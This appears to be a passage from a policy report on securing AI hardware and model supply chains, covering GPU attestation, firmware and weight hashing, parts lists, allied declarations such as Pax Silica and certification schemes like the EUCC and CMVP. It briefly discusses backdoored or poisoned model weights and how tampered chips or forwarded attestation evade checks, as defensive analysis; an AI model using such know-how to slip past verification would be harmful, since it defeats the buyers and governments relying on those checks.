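The buyer could also put a server with deliberately outdated firmware into the sweep each month and time how long staff take to deal with it.

More frequent checks need a more reliable test. Spina and colleagues suggest checking every 60 seconds by default, mainly to catch changes in running software. At a 0.1% error rate, checking all the GPUs that often would produce 14,400 false refusals a day, and about 14 would remain after the repeat test. Once a machine has definitely failed, Spina and colleagues recommend replacing it with a fresh installation instead of repairing it in place. The replacement has to pass every check again and receives none of the old machine's permissions.

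### Three levels of assurance

The checks should match the attacker that the buyer can reasonably expect and the harm a bad answer could do. For example, a firm that uses a chatbot to draft marketing copy has no reason to inspect GPUs under a microscope.

| Check | Ordinary business | Critical infrastructure | National security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Buy from an authorised seller | Ask how the designer and foundry protect the layout, and who audits them | Image a sample of chips |
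| Delivery | Check each chip's certified key | Compare every server with its signed parts list | Add X-rays, electrical tests and seals |
| Firmware | Secure boot and prompt updates | Measured boot with signed reference values for every component | Add outside review of the firmware |
| Running chips | Attest at start-up if data is sensitive | Attest processors and all GPUs daily | Attest continuously, with inspections against physical attack |
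| Weights | Check the signature and hash on download | Hash at every load | Add repeated hashing and rechecks of answers |
| Training | Read the AIBOM | Require provenance records and scan for backdoors | Add audits that repeat parts of the training |

Most of the checks in the first column take staff a few hours to set up and can then run automatically. A power company or hospital in the second column also has to use confidential mode, which can reduce a server's output by about 1% to over a third. This seems worthwhile where a wrong answer could cut off electricity or harm a patient. The third column requires suppliers to open their factories and records, which only a very large customer or a government can demand.

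The best-known scale for AI security comes from RAND (2024), a US research organisation, and grades protection of model weights from level 1 to level 5. According to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a developer at level 1 can resist amateurs, level 3 addresses criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 addresses a state that treats the developer as a priority target. In July 2026 RAND extended the scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) renames the original levels WSL1 to WSL5 and adds ISL1 to ISL5 for protecting research know-how. Judged by the attackers each faces, ordinary business roughly corresponds to WSL2, critical infrastructure to WSL3 or WSL4, and national security to WSL5.

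The match is only rough because RAND grades protection against theft. The 2024 report calls integrity important but does not cover it, and the 2026 extension covers theft and leaks of know-how. The difference is greatest for open models. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that anyone can download, but a ministry running one still needs to know that nobody has altered its copy.

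*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the non-profit SL5 Task Force, fills part of this gap for the top security level. Its aims include integrity, and its assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Under the draft, buyers would test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, checking that the host computer can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. The firmware check involves trying to load unsigned firmware, which is a stronger test than reading a report that the protection is on.

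No buyer can fully meet the draft today. Thiergart and colleagues point to gaps in current chips, such as the reliance of NVIDIA's Blackwell on the processor's TEE to isolate memory and verify code. They aim to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that some measures at their top two levels may need government help.

### How a combined decision goes wrong

A system can easily pass a check when evidence is missing. In Spina and colleagues' scheme, a buyer can mark GPU attestation as optional, and a machine with no GPU then gets "not applicable", which doesn't affect the overall verdict. This is sensible for a file server, but on an AI server it could let a GPU that never sent evidence go unnoticed. A dashboard might show "100% passed" when only 9,200 of 10,000 GPUs had sent evidence.

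The buyer can prevent this by requiring GPU evidence and comparing the number of results with the delivery record. Spina and colleagues also treat a machine as having failed once it misses two reporting intervals. Using a signed statement for each check, as in MITRE's *CRAF Annex A Compliance Control Mapping* (2026), also helps because each statement lists its evidence and gaps are easier to see than in a single verdict.

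Outdated reference values can let a vulnerable machine pass or make a sound one fail. Every reference value should therefore have an expiry date, with a warning about a month ahead and different dates for different components, so that 10,000 GPUs don't all fail at once. The software also has to compare dates between records. In the TRACE sample, the issue time is 23 June 2025, but the public-log address contains 23 June 2026. The mismatch is presumably a mistake in the sample, but a careful verifier would refuse the record.

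The hardest error to notice is a valid record of a different machine. It can happen innocently when a technician moves a GPU to another server, or deliberately when an operator forwards the questions to a sound machine elsewhere. Spina and colleagues tie the evidence to one connection by putting a hash of the connection's public key in the processor's report and deriving the GPU's nonce from that key and the verifier's nonce. In simplified form,

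$$n_{\text{GPU}} = H(pk \,\|\, n)$$

A GPU report from another session then has the wrong nonce. Altered software could still forward the right nonce to a GPU in another server, so the buyer also needs the delivery record to check where each GPU belongs. If GPU 4,071 belongs in rack 12 but its signature arrives from rack 30, the server should stay locked until someone has inspected it in person.

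## What allied governments have agreed so far

The buyer of those 10,000 GPUs wrote its own rules for accepting them. Its suppliers probably sell in many countries and would prefer the same rules in each. Since December 2025, groups of allied governments have published three technical documents and two political declarations on AI supply chains. The technical documents recommend some of the checks on weights and firmware, but none of the five texts requires anyone to carry them out.

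### Advice from eight cyber agencies

The March 2026 guidance on AI supply chains from New Zealand's NCSC contains the most practical advice. Australia holds the copyright, and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States co-signed it. It is for anyone who builds or deploys AI, and each organisation chooses its measures according to its own risks.

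For model weights, the agencies recommend:

- checking each model against a hash or digital signature;
- using file formats that hold only weights and can't run code;
- keeping a register of the model versions that staff have verified, tested and approved;
- requiring an AIBOM and an SBOM, or something equivalent, from suppliers;
- testing the model's behaviour before use and at intervals afterwards.

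An organisation that did all this would catch most tampering between publication and download. The last item matters because, as the agencies acknowledge, a matching hash does not rule out changes made before publication.

Two of their other suggestions are harder to follow. They suggest pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before using it, to disrupt hidden malware or poisoning. Each of these steps changes the model's hash, so the user has to check the developer's signature before altering the model. They also suggest "reproducible builds", in which the developer releases a model's components with instructions, and the user assembles the model and compares checksums. This may work for small models, but repeating the training of a large one is rarely practical.

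The agencies devote less than a page to hardware. They sensibly advise treating it "like any other integrated technology", which includes enforcing signed drivers and firmware, turning on verified boot (another name for secure boot), keeping logs and putting management functions on a separate network.

However, the guidance doesn't mention measured boot, attestation or the certified keys in GPUs, so a reader would have no reason to request a signed report from a GPU. It also tells users to make sure hardware is free from malicious content but doesn't explain how. This is probably enough for a firm that drafts marketing copy, but Luxembourg's agency would need more.

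### The G7's list for AI systems

Buyers can compare AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) more easily if every supplier fills in the same fields. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group proposed a common set in *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which CISA (2026) announced on 12 May. Agencies from all seven G7 countries published the document in collaboration with the European Commission, and the Italian and German agencies led the work. The proposed set has 50 elements in seven clusters.

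| Cluster | Elements | Most useful entries for detecting tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The signature of whoever wrote the list |
| System-level properties | 9 | The system's components and the data flowing between them |
| Models | 13 | The model's hash and the hash algorithm |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's hash and origin |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Firmware and other software, and a link to an HBOM |
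| Security properties | 4 | Security certificates and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Scores for resistance to manipulation |

The elements are voluntary, and the working group states that they create no requirements, standards or legislation. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a page by France's cyber agency ANSSI, says the list will probably change as AI develops.

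The model hash is the most valuable entry, but the working group accepts a hash of "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts". One supplier could hash a single weights file and another the whole signed manifest, so a buyer would see two different hashes for the same release. The hash-algorithm entry also leaves out whether the developer hashed the file in pieces. Luxembourg's agency could avoid both problems by requiring in its contract that Mistral enter the hash of its signed manifest and compute it with a specified tool.

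The G7's format lets someone who writes the list without access to the model's files enter "unknown" for the hash. A supplier could therefore follow the format and still give the buyer no way to check the weights.

Only one of the 50 elements lists hardware, and it does so by linking to an HBOM if one already exists. No element holds an attestation report or the measurements a machine should give.

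The working group acknowledges that an AIBOM alone isn't enough and recommends connecting it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. It also considered adding an entry for how much autonomy an AI system has, but left it out, partly because countries may handle that question differently.

### Software lists and fourteen countries

Drivers, firmware and the programs that serve a model also need a parts list. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) sets out what it should contain. CISA published it on 29 July with 17 other agencies, from 14 countries in total:

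- the United States and Canada;
- Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and India;
- France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands;
- Czechia, Poland and Slovakia.

India's inclusion is the most surprising, since it isn't a treaty ally of the United States. The United Kingdom and Singapore are not on the list, although both backed the eight-country guidance. The European Commission contributed to the text but notes that the text doesn't bind it or interpret EU law.

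The document replaces a 2021 US list. It adds a hash for each component, the name of the hash algorithm and the author's signature. Components can include firmware, and every new release should come with a new list. If NVIDIA, Dell and the makers of the network cards all supplied such lists, Luxembourg's agency would get signed hashes of the firmware its servers should run. The hashes might not match the measurements a machine records at start-up, because it may measure a file in parts or together with its settings. They would still give the agency a good basis for its reference values.

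The author must also now state whether missing information is unknown or withheld, which helps buyers of products with closed firmware. A buyer may treat the list as incomplete if the author withholds essential details.

The elements apply to AI software too, but CISA and its partners added none specifically for AI and refer readers to the G7's work. They also let SBOM authors omit files that aren't code. A safetensors file contains no code, so a supplier could reasonably leave the weights out of an ordinary SBOM. A buyer who wants the weights listed should ask for an AIBOM as well.

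CISA and its partners create no new requirements, but some national or regional laws do. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a software bill of materials (SBOM) in their technical documentation.

### Pax Silica and its members

Pax Silica is a US-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI, including minerals, energy, chips and data centres. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched it in December 2025. Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, sets out the signatories' beliefs and intentions. They encourage partnerships in areas including foundation models and semiconductors, and recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies to "protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from undue access, influence, or control". They call for "trustworthy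 systems" but do not define them or agree on any inspection, certificate or technical test.

Reports of Pax Silica's membership differ, partly because it has grown quickly. The table combines the totals in ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) with the State Department's June list, as reported in Hamamoto's *From Blacklist Screening to Proof of Origin* (2026).

| Date | New signatories | Total |
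|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| Before the June 2026 summit | Finland, India, Norway, Philippines, Qatar, Sweden, United Arab Emirates | 14 |
| 25–26 June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama | 24 |
| By August 2026 | One more | 25 |

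Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counted nine new parties, not ten, on 25 June, the first day of the summit. The figure of 35 countries in some reports refers to a separate statement on AI opportunity, which favours light regulation and wider AI use.

Luxembourg was not on the June list, but the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) confirms that the Commission signed for the EU. Taiwan's absence matters more because TSMC makes most of NVIDIA's GPUs there. According to Hamamoto, Taiwan endorsed the declaration's principles in a joint statement with the United States but did not sign the declaration. Any Pax Silica rule on how foundries protect their layout files would therefore need a separate arrangement with Taiwan.

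### Pax Pass and the Silicon Highway

At the June summit Helberg announced Pax Pass, a platform for partners that ship valuable AI products through Panama. He describes it in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* as a combination of pre-approved fast processing, cargo verification and AI risk assessment. In August the State Department gave applicants 13 days to bid on a "Silicon Highway" with almost the same features, also starting in Panama, so the two are probably one project. The funding notice, which Hamamoto quotes, calls for "cryptographic cargo verification".

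This is the closest Pax Silica has come to a technical check, but it is unclear what the check would prove. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), the State Department named no preferred standard for connecting the platform to other systems and left applicants to propose their own approaches. A signed credential for a crate could show who packed it and which ports it passed through, but it would show that the GPUs inside were genuine only if it also identified their certified keys and the buyer tested those keys on arrival. There is also little reason to ship GPUs from Taiwan to Europe through Panama.

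Funding is also uncertain. The State Department proposed up to $50 million for the platform, but the public listing gives the programme's estimated total funding as $0. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won an award or started work. In March the department also said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of that Congress had approved or the department had spent.

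G42, an AI firm in Abu Dhabi, has proposed a more technical approach. It wants to give continuous evidence of where the advanced US chips in its data centres are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* reports that G42 would use cryptographic tracking instead of periodic audits and offered the system as a model for other Pax Silica countries. The system could help detect diverted chips, but G42 would be reporting on its own data centres, so a government would still need a way to check the reports independently.

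### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten countries signed a further declaration in San Francisco on 15 November 2026: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is called the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would probably sign the following week. On 18 November, Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) still reported ten signatories.

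The declaration proposes five working groups:

- innovation policy;
- adoption of advanced AI;
- supply-chain cooperation;
- secure industrial hubs;
- technology security and resilience.

A common method for checking chips would fit best in the last group. The declaration does not yet specify how governments will carry out their commitments, according to Bureaucracy Times. It imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

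Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, describes the signatories' aim as preventing the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. Their main concern also differs from that of a buyer worried about tampering. Measures against smuggling might reveal that a chip has gone to the wrong country, but they wouldn't reveal altered firmware on a chip delivered as intended.

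Pax Silica has produced few results so far. Bean found in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that the initiative's backers had not yet announced any clear and practical partnerships between governments and companies, and called for specific projects by the first anniversary in December 2026. The initiative is only a year old, and working groups could still produce standards.

### Checks that no agreement covers

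The joint texts recommend checks on files much more often than checks on hardware.

| Check | Agreed so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Nothing specific | Tests for hardware Trojans, or rules for protecting layouts at foundries |
| Delivery | A link to an HBOM, if one exists (G7) | Tests of chip keys and signed parts lists on arrival |
| Location | Nothing for installed chips; the Panama project would cover cargo | Timed replies or inspections |
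| Firmware at start-up | Signed firmware and verified boot (eight countries); hashes of components, including firmware (14 countries) | Measured boot and shared reference values |
| Running chips | Nothing | Attestation, with seals or inspections against physical attack |
| Weights on download | Hashes and signatures (eight countries); a model hash (G7) | One agreed way to compute the hash |
| Weights in use | Monitoring of inputs and outputs (eight countries) | Evidence of which weights the machine has loaded |
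| Training | Tests of behaviour (eight countries); hashes and origins of datasets (G7) | Signed records of each training stage |

The most serious gap is the lack of any agreement on attestation, because GPUs that governments are buying already support it. The US Chip Security Act would require some location checks, but it would be one country's law and would not require chips to prove what firmware they are running.

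The agencies may have had good reasons to leave out attestation. They wrote for organisations of every size, and each chip maker has its own certificates and reference values. A general instruction to "use attestation" would be of little use without rules on which measurements to accept and how recent a report must be.

The groups of countries only partly overlap. Japan and the United States are the only countries that backed all five texts. Canada helped write all three technical documents but was not on Pax Silica's June list. The United Arab Emirates signed both declarations but none of the technical documents.

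For now, Luxembourg's agency could use the G7 list in its contract with Mistral and the 2026 SBOM elements in its hardware contracts. It would have to write the attestation clause itself and specify which NVIDIA certificates, driver versions and measurements it accepts. An agency in Belgium buying the same servers could write a different clause, and Dell would then have to supply different evidence for identical machines.

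## How allied countries could run joint standards

Belgium and Luxembourg wouldn't need separate attestation clauses for identical Dell servers if each accepted evidence that the other had already checked. Governments have shared the testing of security products in this way since the 1990s. Any joint scheme has to settle:

- who writes the requirements;
- who tests products against them;
- who issues certificates;
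- who holds the reference values;
- who can withdraw a certificate or revoke a key;
- which countries and companies may join.

Four existing schemes show different ways to run joint standards. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), about 30 countries accept one another's security certificates. The European Union has its own scheme, the EUCC, which is also based on the Common Criteria. The United States and Canada jointly run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which checks encryption products against the FIPS 140 standard. The mobile-phone industry has the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS).

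| Choice | CCRA | EUCC | CMVP | NESAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the requirements | International groups of experts | The EU, from the Common Criteria | NIST | Two industry bodies, GSMA and 3GPP |
| Who tests | Laboratories that each country approves | Accredited laboratories | Accredited laboratories | Accredited laboratories, plus auditors who visit the maker |
| Who issues certificates | National bodies | Public or private certification bodies | Both governments together | Nobody |
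| Who withdraws them | The body that issued them | The body that issued them | Both governments together | Nobody |
| Who may join | Countries, some of which only accept certificates | EU members, and others by treaty | Any maker may apply | Any maker may apply |

None of the four supplies current firmware measurements to the verifiers that check running machines. Allies would have to build that part themselves.

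### Where Common Criteria recognition stops

The Common Criteria define seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). At EAL1, a laboratory mainly tests whether a product's security functions work as described. Higher levels require the laboratory to study the design in more depth, and EAL7 requires formal proofs.

CCRA members recognise one another's certificates at EAL1 and EAL2. They recognise certificates up to EAL4 only for products that follow a collaborative protection profile, a set of requirements that an international group has agreed for one type of product. Members should treat any other certificate at EAL3 or above as EAL2, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*. If Germany certified a security chip at EAL5 without such a profile, Japan would have to recognise the certificate only up to EAL2. Before 2014, members recognised certificates up to EAL4 for all products.

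This cautious limit on mutual recognition is a problem for AI chips, because a laboratory is more likely to find a subtle firmware flaw in the more rigorous evaluations that the limit excludes. Collaborative profiles are a remedy that carries over here. A profile for accelerators could list the components a GPU must measure, the contents of its attestation report and the attacks that every laboratory must try.

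Countries can also join the CCRA to accept certificates without issuing their own, as Cyprus did in August 2025 (Common Criteria's *News and Events*). Luxembourg could join a scheme for AI chips on similar terms without paying for its own laboratories.

### Europe's single scheme

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets the rules for the EUCC certification scheme. A laboratory evaluates the product, a certification body reviews the work and issues the certificate, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the certificate. Makers can't assess their own products. Certificates come in two levels, "substantial" and "high", and normally last up to five years. National authorities check at least 4% of certificates each year. Counterparts from other countries must assess the bodies that issue "high" certificates at least every five years.

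Several of these rules would suit AI hardware:

- A laboratory can evaluate a product on top of a part that already has a certificate. One evaluation of a root of trust could therefore serve many GPUs and servers. If the part turns out to have a flaw, its maker must warn the holders of certificates that depend on it.
- The maker must keep a specimen of the product for at least five years after the certificate ends. Inspectors who suspected a hardware Trojan would then have an older chip for comparison, though it might contain the same Trojan.
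- The certification body must withdraw a certificate if the product has a serious flaw that nobody can fix.

The last rule could cause problems for Intel, because no update can fix the weakness behind TEE.fail in current processors. But a certificate might remain valid if its scope assumed a locked server room, because the attack would then be outside what the laboratory had tested. Buyers therefore need to check a certificate's scope as well as its level.

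The EUCC has replaced the EU's older national certification schemes, which have been unable to issue new certificates since March 2026, according to *One year of EUCC* by the testing company atsec. However, the EU acknowledged the "limited uptake" of its wider certification framework in a January 2026 proposal, which seeks to deliver new schemes faster.

### The queue for American and Canadian certificates

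The CMVP has plenty of demand because US federal agencies must buy validated products. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, agencies must treat data protected by unvalidated encryption as unencrypted. The program has validated more than 5,000 modules (the chips, programs or devices that do the encrypting), and over 1,000 are currently active. The two governments make each validation decision jointly, so neither has to assess the other's certificates.

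They also share one validation queue. NIST's latest 30 validations took 348 days on average, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The responsible NIST laboratory had lost about 89 employees in a year, so Canadian buyers were waiting partly because of American staff cuts.

In a conference presentation, Lawlor (2025) reported that the program had 236 modules in process and about 15 staff in September 2025, and aimed to have no queue by mid-2026. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* still contained 182 modules, 174 of them named. Only 12 of the named modules were waiting for a review to begin. Most of the others were under review or held up by reviewers' comments, so more reviewers would help only if laboratories also submitted cleaner reports.

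For example, SafeLogic submitted a software module with quantum-resistant algorithms to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) on 19 May (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). Six months later, the two sides were still resolving comments.

FIPS 140 also covers only encryption, so a GPU could contain a validated module and still run altered firmware elsewhere on the chip. Allies would benefit from copying the purchasing rule and the joint decision, but they would need many more reviewers.

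### How Germany turned an industry scheme into law

Under NESAS, a security scheme for mobile-network equipment, auditors examine how a company develops its products, and accredited laboratories then run test cases from 3GPP, the body that writes mobile-network standards. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, publishes the results but does not certify companies or products. Companies from any country may take part.

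Governments can build their own certificates on this work. GSMA's *FS.14 v2.3 NESAS Security Test Laboratory Accreditation* (2023) allows outside "scheme owners" to use its specifications. Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, did so in July 2022, and its version is now the only one Germany permits for equipment that performs core 5G functions. Since 1 January 2026, companies have needed certificates for critical components before first using them in public 5G networks (BSI).

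German companies objected. Bitkom, the country's digital industry association, argued in its position paper *NESAS CCS-GI* (2025) that countries in a single European market should avoid acting alone. In a separate filing, *Anpassung der 5G-Zertifizierungspflicht unter NESAS CCS-GI* (2025), it asked for a delay so that testing capacity could grow. Bitkom's members had an interest in delay, but capacity was a fair concern. NCC Group (2026) says it was one of two NESAS auditors worldwide when it became one in 2022.

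In a GSMA presentation, Leadbeater listed test cases with ambiguous or subjective wording among the things to improve. Two laboratories could interpret such a test differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same router. An accelerator standard would have the same problem if it required measuring "all relevant firmware" without naming each component.

### Three models for AI chips and weights

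**Mutual recognition.** Each country certifies products under its own scheme and accepts certificates from the others. Governments keep control and can use laboratories they already have. But ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, and if each pair negotiated separately they would need

$$\frac{10 \times 9}{2} = 45$$

agreements. One treaty for all ten would be simpler to run but harder to conclude. The EUCC rules show how much a partner may have to accept. A country outside the EU needs an independent public authority that can impose penalties, an accreditation body, and procedures for vulnerabilities and complaints. For "high" certificates, the agreement must also set up joint assessments of the certification bodies.

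Joint standards would be most valuable between the EU and the United States, since the largest AI chip designers are American. In June 2026, DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a European technology trade association, called on both sides to start work on a phased cybersecurity agreement, beginning with product assurance.

Allied countries could set up a joint office to review the work of accredited laboratories and make every certification decision, as the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) does for the United States and Canada. A single standard and a single list of withdrawn certificates would help countries with few experts. But the office could become a bottleneck, and members would argue over who pays for it and who may overrule it.

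Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (July 2026) shares some features with this model. It recommends coalitions of trusted partners, AI systems that continuously produce evidence of their own compliance, and outside overseers to check them. However, the rules would come largely from US export policy, so partners would have less say than in a joint office.

Alvarez & Marsal, a consultancy, declares its interest in the proposal. It oversees part of a supercomputer at KAUST, a Saudi university, with US Commerce Department approval. The proposal's main examples are that machine and G42's system in Abu Dhabi. Both had support from heads of state and individually negotiated export licences, and the consultancy acknowledges that later projects are unlikely to get the same treatment. The two examples are reasonable evidence that such oversight can work, but much weaker evidence that it would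 work for ordinary buyers.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that rival powers would need far more reassurance about the chips than allies would. Allies could begin with published reference values and a few joint inspections.

**Allied governments could require an industry standard in their purchasing contracts.** Companies would write the specifications. This approach can move quickly because no parliament has to ratify anything, but companies might set tests they already pass.

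The Linux Foundation (2026) launched the Appia Foundation on 17 June 2026 with 13 members, including Arm, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Ericsson and Siemens. One layer of Appia's specifications will contain requirements and guidance, and another will contain material for assessors, such as test criteria. A supplier that meets the relevant parts can pass its evidence to customers. For example, if Mistral proved that its release process met Appia's criteria, Luxembourg wouldn't have to assess that process again.

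OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says a common technical language could help national institutions trust one another's work, a benefit beyond saving money. Appia could therefore supply the tests for a mutual-recognition agreement, though it isn't one itself.

It is too early to tell whether the tests will be demanding. The members write them in working groups, according to Nemko Digital, which sells assessments of AI systems and so has a reason to want many of them. NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and TSMC were not among the initial members, and the launch announcement focuses on models, systems and applications. Hardware attestation would need its own specification, perhaps from the Trusted Computing Group or the IETF.

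Combining two of the models would probably be the most practical start. Industry bodies could specify the evidence, and governments could turn that specification into a collaborative profile and recognise certificates based on it. A shared body makes more sense for the few products that armies and intelligence services buy, because the queue would be shorter and a weak national laboratory could do more damage.

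### Verifiers that accept one another's results

A certificate describes a design that a laboratory examined, perhaps two years ago. To learn what a particular GPU is running today, a buyer needs attestation, and allied countries would need a way to share its results. Under the passport model, this could work as follows:

1. The chip maker signs the reference values for each firmware release and puts them in a public log.
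2. At least two national authorities review the release and countersign the values.
3. A verifier in the Netherlands checks a machine against those values. It signs a result that contains the chips' identities, the time and a hash of the policy it applied.
4. A hospital in Belgium checks that the Dutch verifier is on the shared list, that the result is recent and that Belgium accepts the policy.

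Without the policy hash, "pass" could mean different things in two countries. For example, the Dutch verifier might accept a driver from March while the Belgian hospital requires one from June. The IETF's draft format for attestation results and TRACE are possible starting points for a joint standard.

The shared log would help expose altered firmware that a vendor had approved for only one country, but it would not expose a false chip key.

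Somebody has to sign the list of approved verifiers. If one country held the only key, a thief or a hostile government could add a false verifier for everyone. Instead, five countries could each hold a key, with three signatures needed for any change. Suppose each key has an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a year. The chance that a thief gets at least three is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.02)^k(0.98)^{5-k} \approx 0.008\%$$

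If each of the five keys had a 2% chance of being stolen and any one key were enough to sign the list, the chance of a successful theft would be $1-0.98^5$, or about 9.6%. Requiring three signatures lowers that to about 0.008% if the thefts are independent, but the real risk is higher if all five countries use the same model of key-storage device. The three-signature rule also means the remaining countries can still sign the list if two lose their keys or refuse to sign.

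After a theft comes to light, the remaining exposure depends on how long people take to report it, how long the signers take to act, how often verifiers fetch the list and how long old results stay valid:

$$W = t_{\text{report}} + t_{\text{sign}} + t_{\text{refresh}} + t_{\text{result}}$$

With 24 hours to report, two hours to sign, hourly refreshes and results that last five minutes, $W$ is about 27 hours. Daily refreshes and day-long results would raise it to 74 hours. These limits are invented, but they show why a scheme for AI chips needs deadlines in hours. The EUCC requires makers to send their analysis of a flaw "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in hours. Its certification bodies can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days, but a suspended certificate remains valid, so software that checks only validity would still accept the product.

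Emergency powers also need a limit. A sensible rule would let any one country suspend a verifier or chip key for 72 hours but require three signatures to make the suspension permanent. Those 72 hours are long enough to investigate a theft, and the signature requirement would prevent one government from shutting down an ally's data centre indefinitely.

### Designed in the US, made in Taiwan, run in the Netherlands

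Suppose the Belgian hospital rents NVIDIA GPUs in the Dutch data centre and runs a model on them. Different people vouch for each step.

| Step | Whose signature counts | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Design in the US | NVIDIA's, on the layout file; a laboratory's, on its evaluation | The laboratory missed a Trojan in the design |
| Manufacture in Taiwan | An accredited auditor's, on the factory report; NVIDIA's, on each chip's key | Somebody altered the masks between audits |
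| Delivery | The server maker's, on the parts list; the data centre's, on its arrival test | A part without a key is counterfeit |
| Firmware | NVIDIA's, on the release; two national authorities', on the reference values | The reviewers overlooked a flaw |
| Operation in the Netherlands | The chips', on the evidence; the Dutch verifier's, on the result | Somebody extracted a chip's key |
| Weights | The developer's, on the manifest | The developer trained in a backdoor |
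| Use in Belgium | The hospital's, on its decision to accept | The hospital's policy is too lax |

Under the CCRA, an American Common Criteria certificate for the GPU would count only as EAL2 unless the laboratory had used a collaborative profile. NVIDIA could avoid this limit by applying directly to a European certification body, but it might then have to show the laboratory its source code.

Taiwan hasn't signed the Pax Silica declaration, but a European auditor can supply the evidence the hospital needs about TSMC's factory without Taiwan's government signing anything. TrustCB's *What happens to independent site certification with EUCC?*, from a Dutch certifier, reports that manufacturers will still be able to use one site audit for several products and certification bodies. TSMC wouldn't have to admit a new team for every chip and country. The audit would still be evidence about procedures,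 with all the limits of factory accreditation.

If the Chip Security Act becomes law, the United States might also want evidence of where the GPUs are, which the hospital could store with the rest.

### Objections to joint standards

European governments might worry that a shared standard would lock in American suppliers. Under the 2025 trade framework, the EU is to buy $40 billion of US-made AI chips and match US security requirements, according to Nextgov's *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales* (2025). A standard written around NVIDIA's attestation format would make switching suppliers even harder. Allies could reduce this lock-in by specifying what the evidence must prove instead of which product must produce it. They could also require vendors to supply reference values and revocation data that work offline. But they would still depend on NVIDIA to sign the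 firmware until they had competing chips to use.

Vendors also have reason to hesitate, because their designs and source code are valuable secrets. The EUCC already asks for source code where necessary and requires everyone involved to protect it. One evaluation accepted by ten countries would expose the code to fewer people than ten separate evaluations. Sharing an evaluation is less reassuring when it requires a complete chip layout, which would be very useful to an attacker at the foundry, so few laboratories should ever hold one.

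Slow validation is a harder problem. If a maker released firmware every three months, three newer versions would be out by the time a 348-day validation finished. The EUCC also requires the maker to sell products "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory examined. A buyer could then have to choose between certified firmware with a known flaw and fixed firmware without a certificate, and the fixed version is nearly always the better choice.

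Certification schemes are beginning to adapt. A December 2025 European Union amendment to the EUCC defines major and minor changes and lets certification bodies consider a whole product series. NIST published a draft on automating CMVP submissions in 2026. For accelerators, a laboratory could spend months reviewing the read-only code and update process, which change slowly, and hours reviewing each new release. Verifiers would learn from the signed reference values which releases had passed the shorter review.

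Certification can also shut out small companies. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that FIPS 140-3 certification costs $200,000 or more and takes 18 to 30 months. A $200,000 cost adds 20 cents per chip for a company that sells a million chips, but $200 per chip for one that sells a thousand. Governments could pay part of the cost or require full evaluations only for critical uses.

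Developers of open-weight models need a different arrangement. A university can sign a manifest for almost nothing, but it can't certify every fine-tuned version that others make. It could take part if the standard required only a signature, a safe file format and an accurate AI bill of materials (AIBOM). Requiring a certificate for every release would mostly protect large companies, and it wouldn't reliably detect backdoors.

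A government could also use a standard to keep out foreign competitors. It might demand tests that only domestic laboratories offer or, as China did with the H20, cite a technical danger without publishing evidence. Publishing the tests and accepting results from any accredited laboratory would make such protectionism harder to hide.

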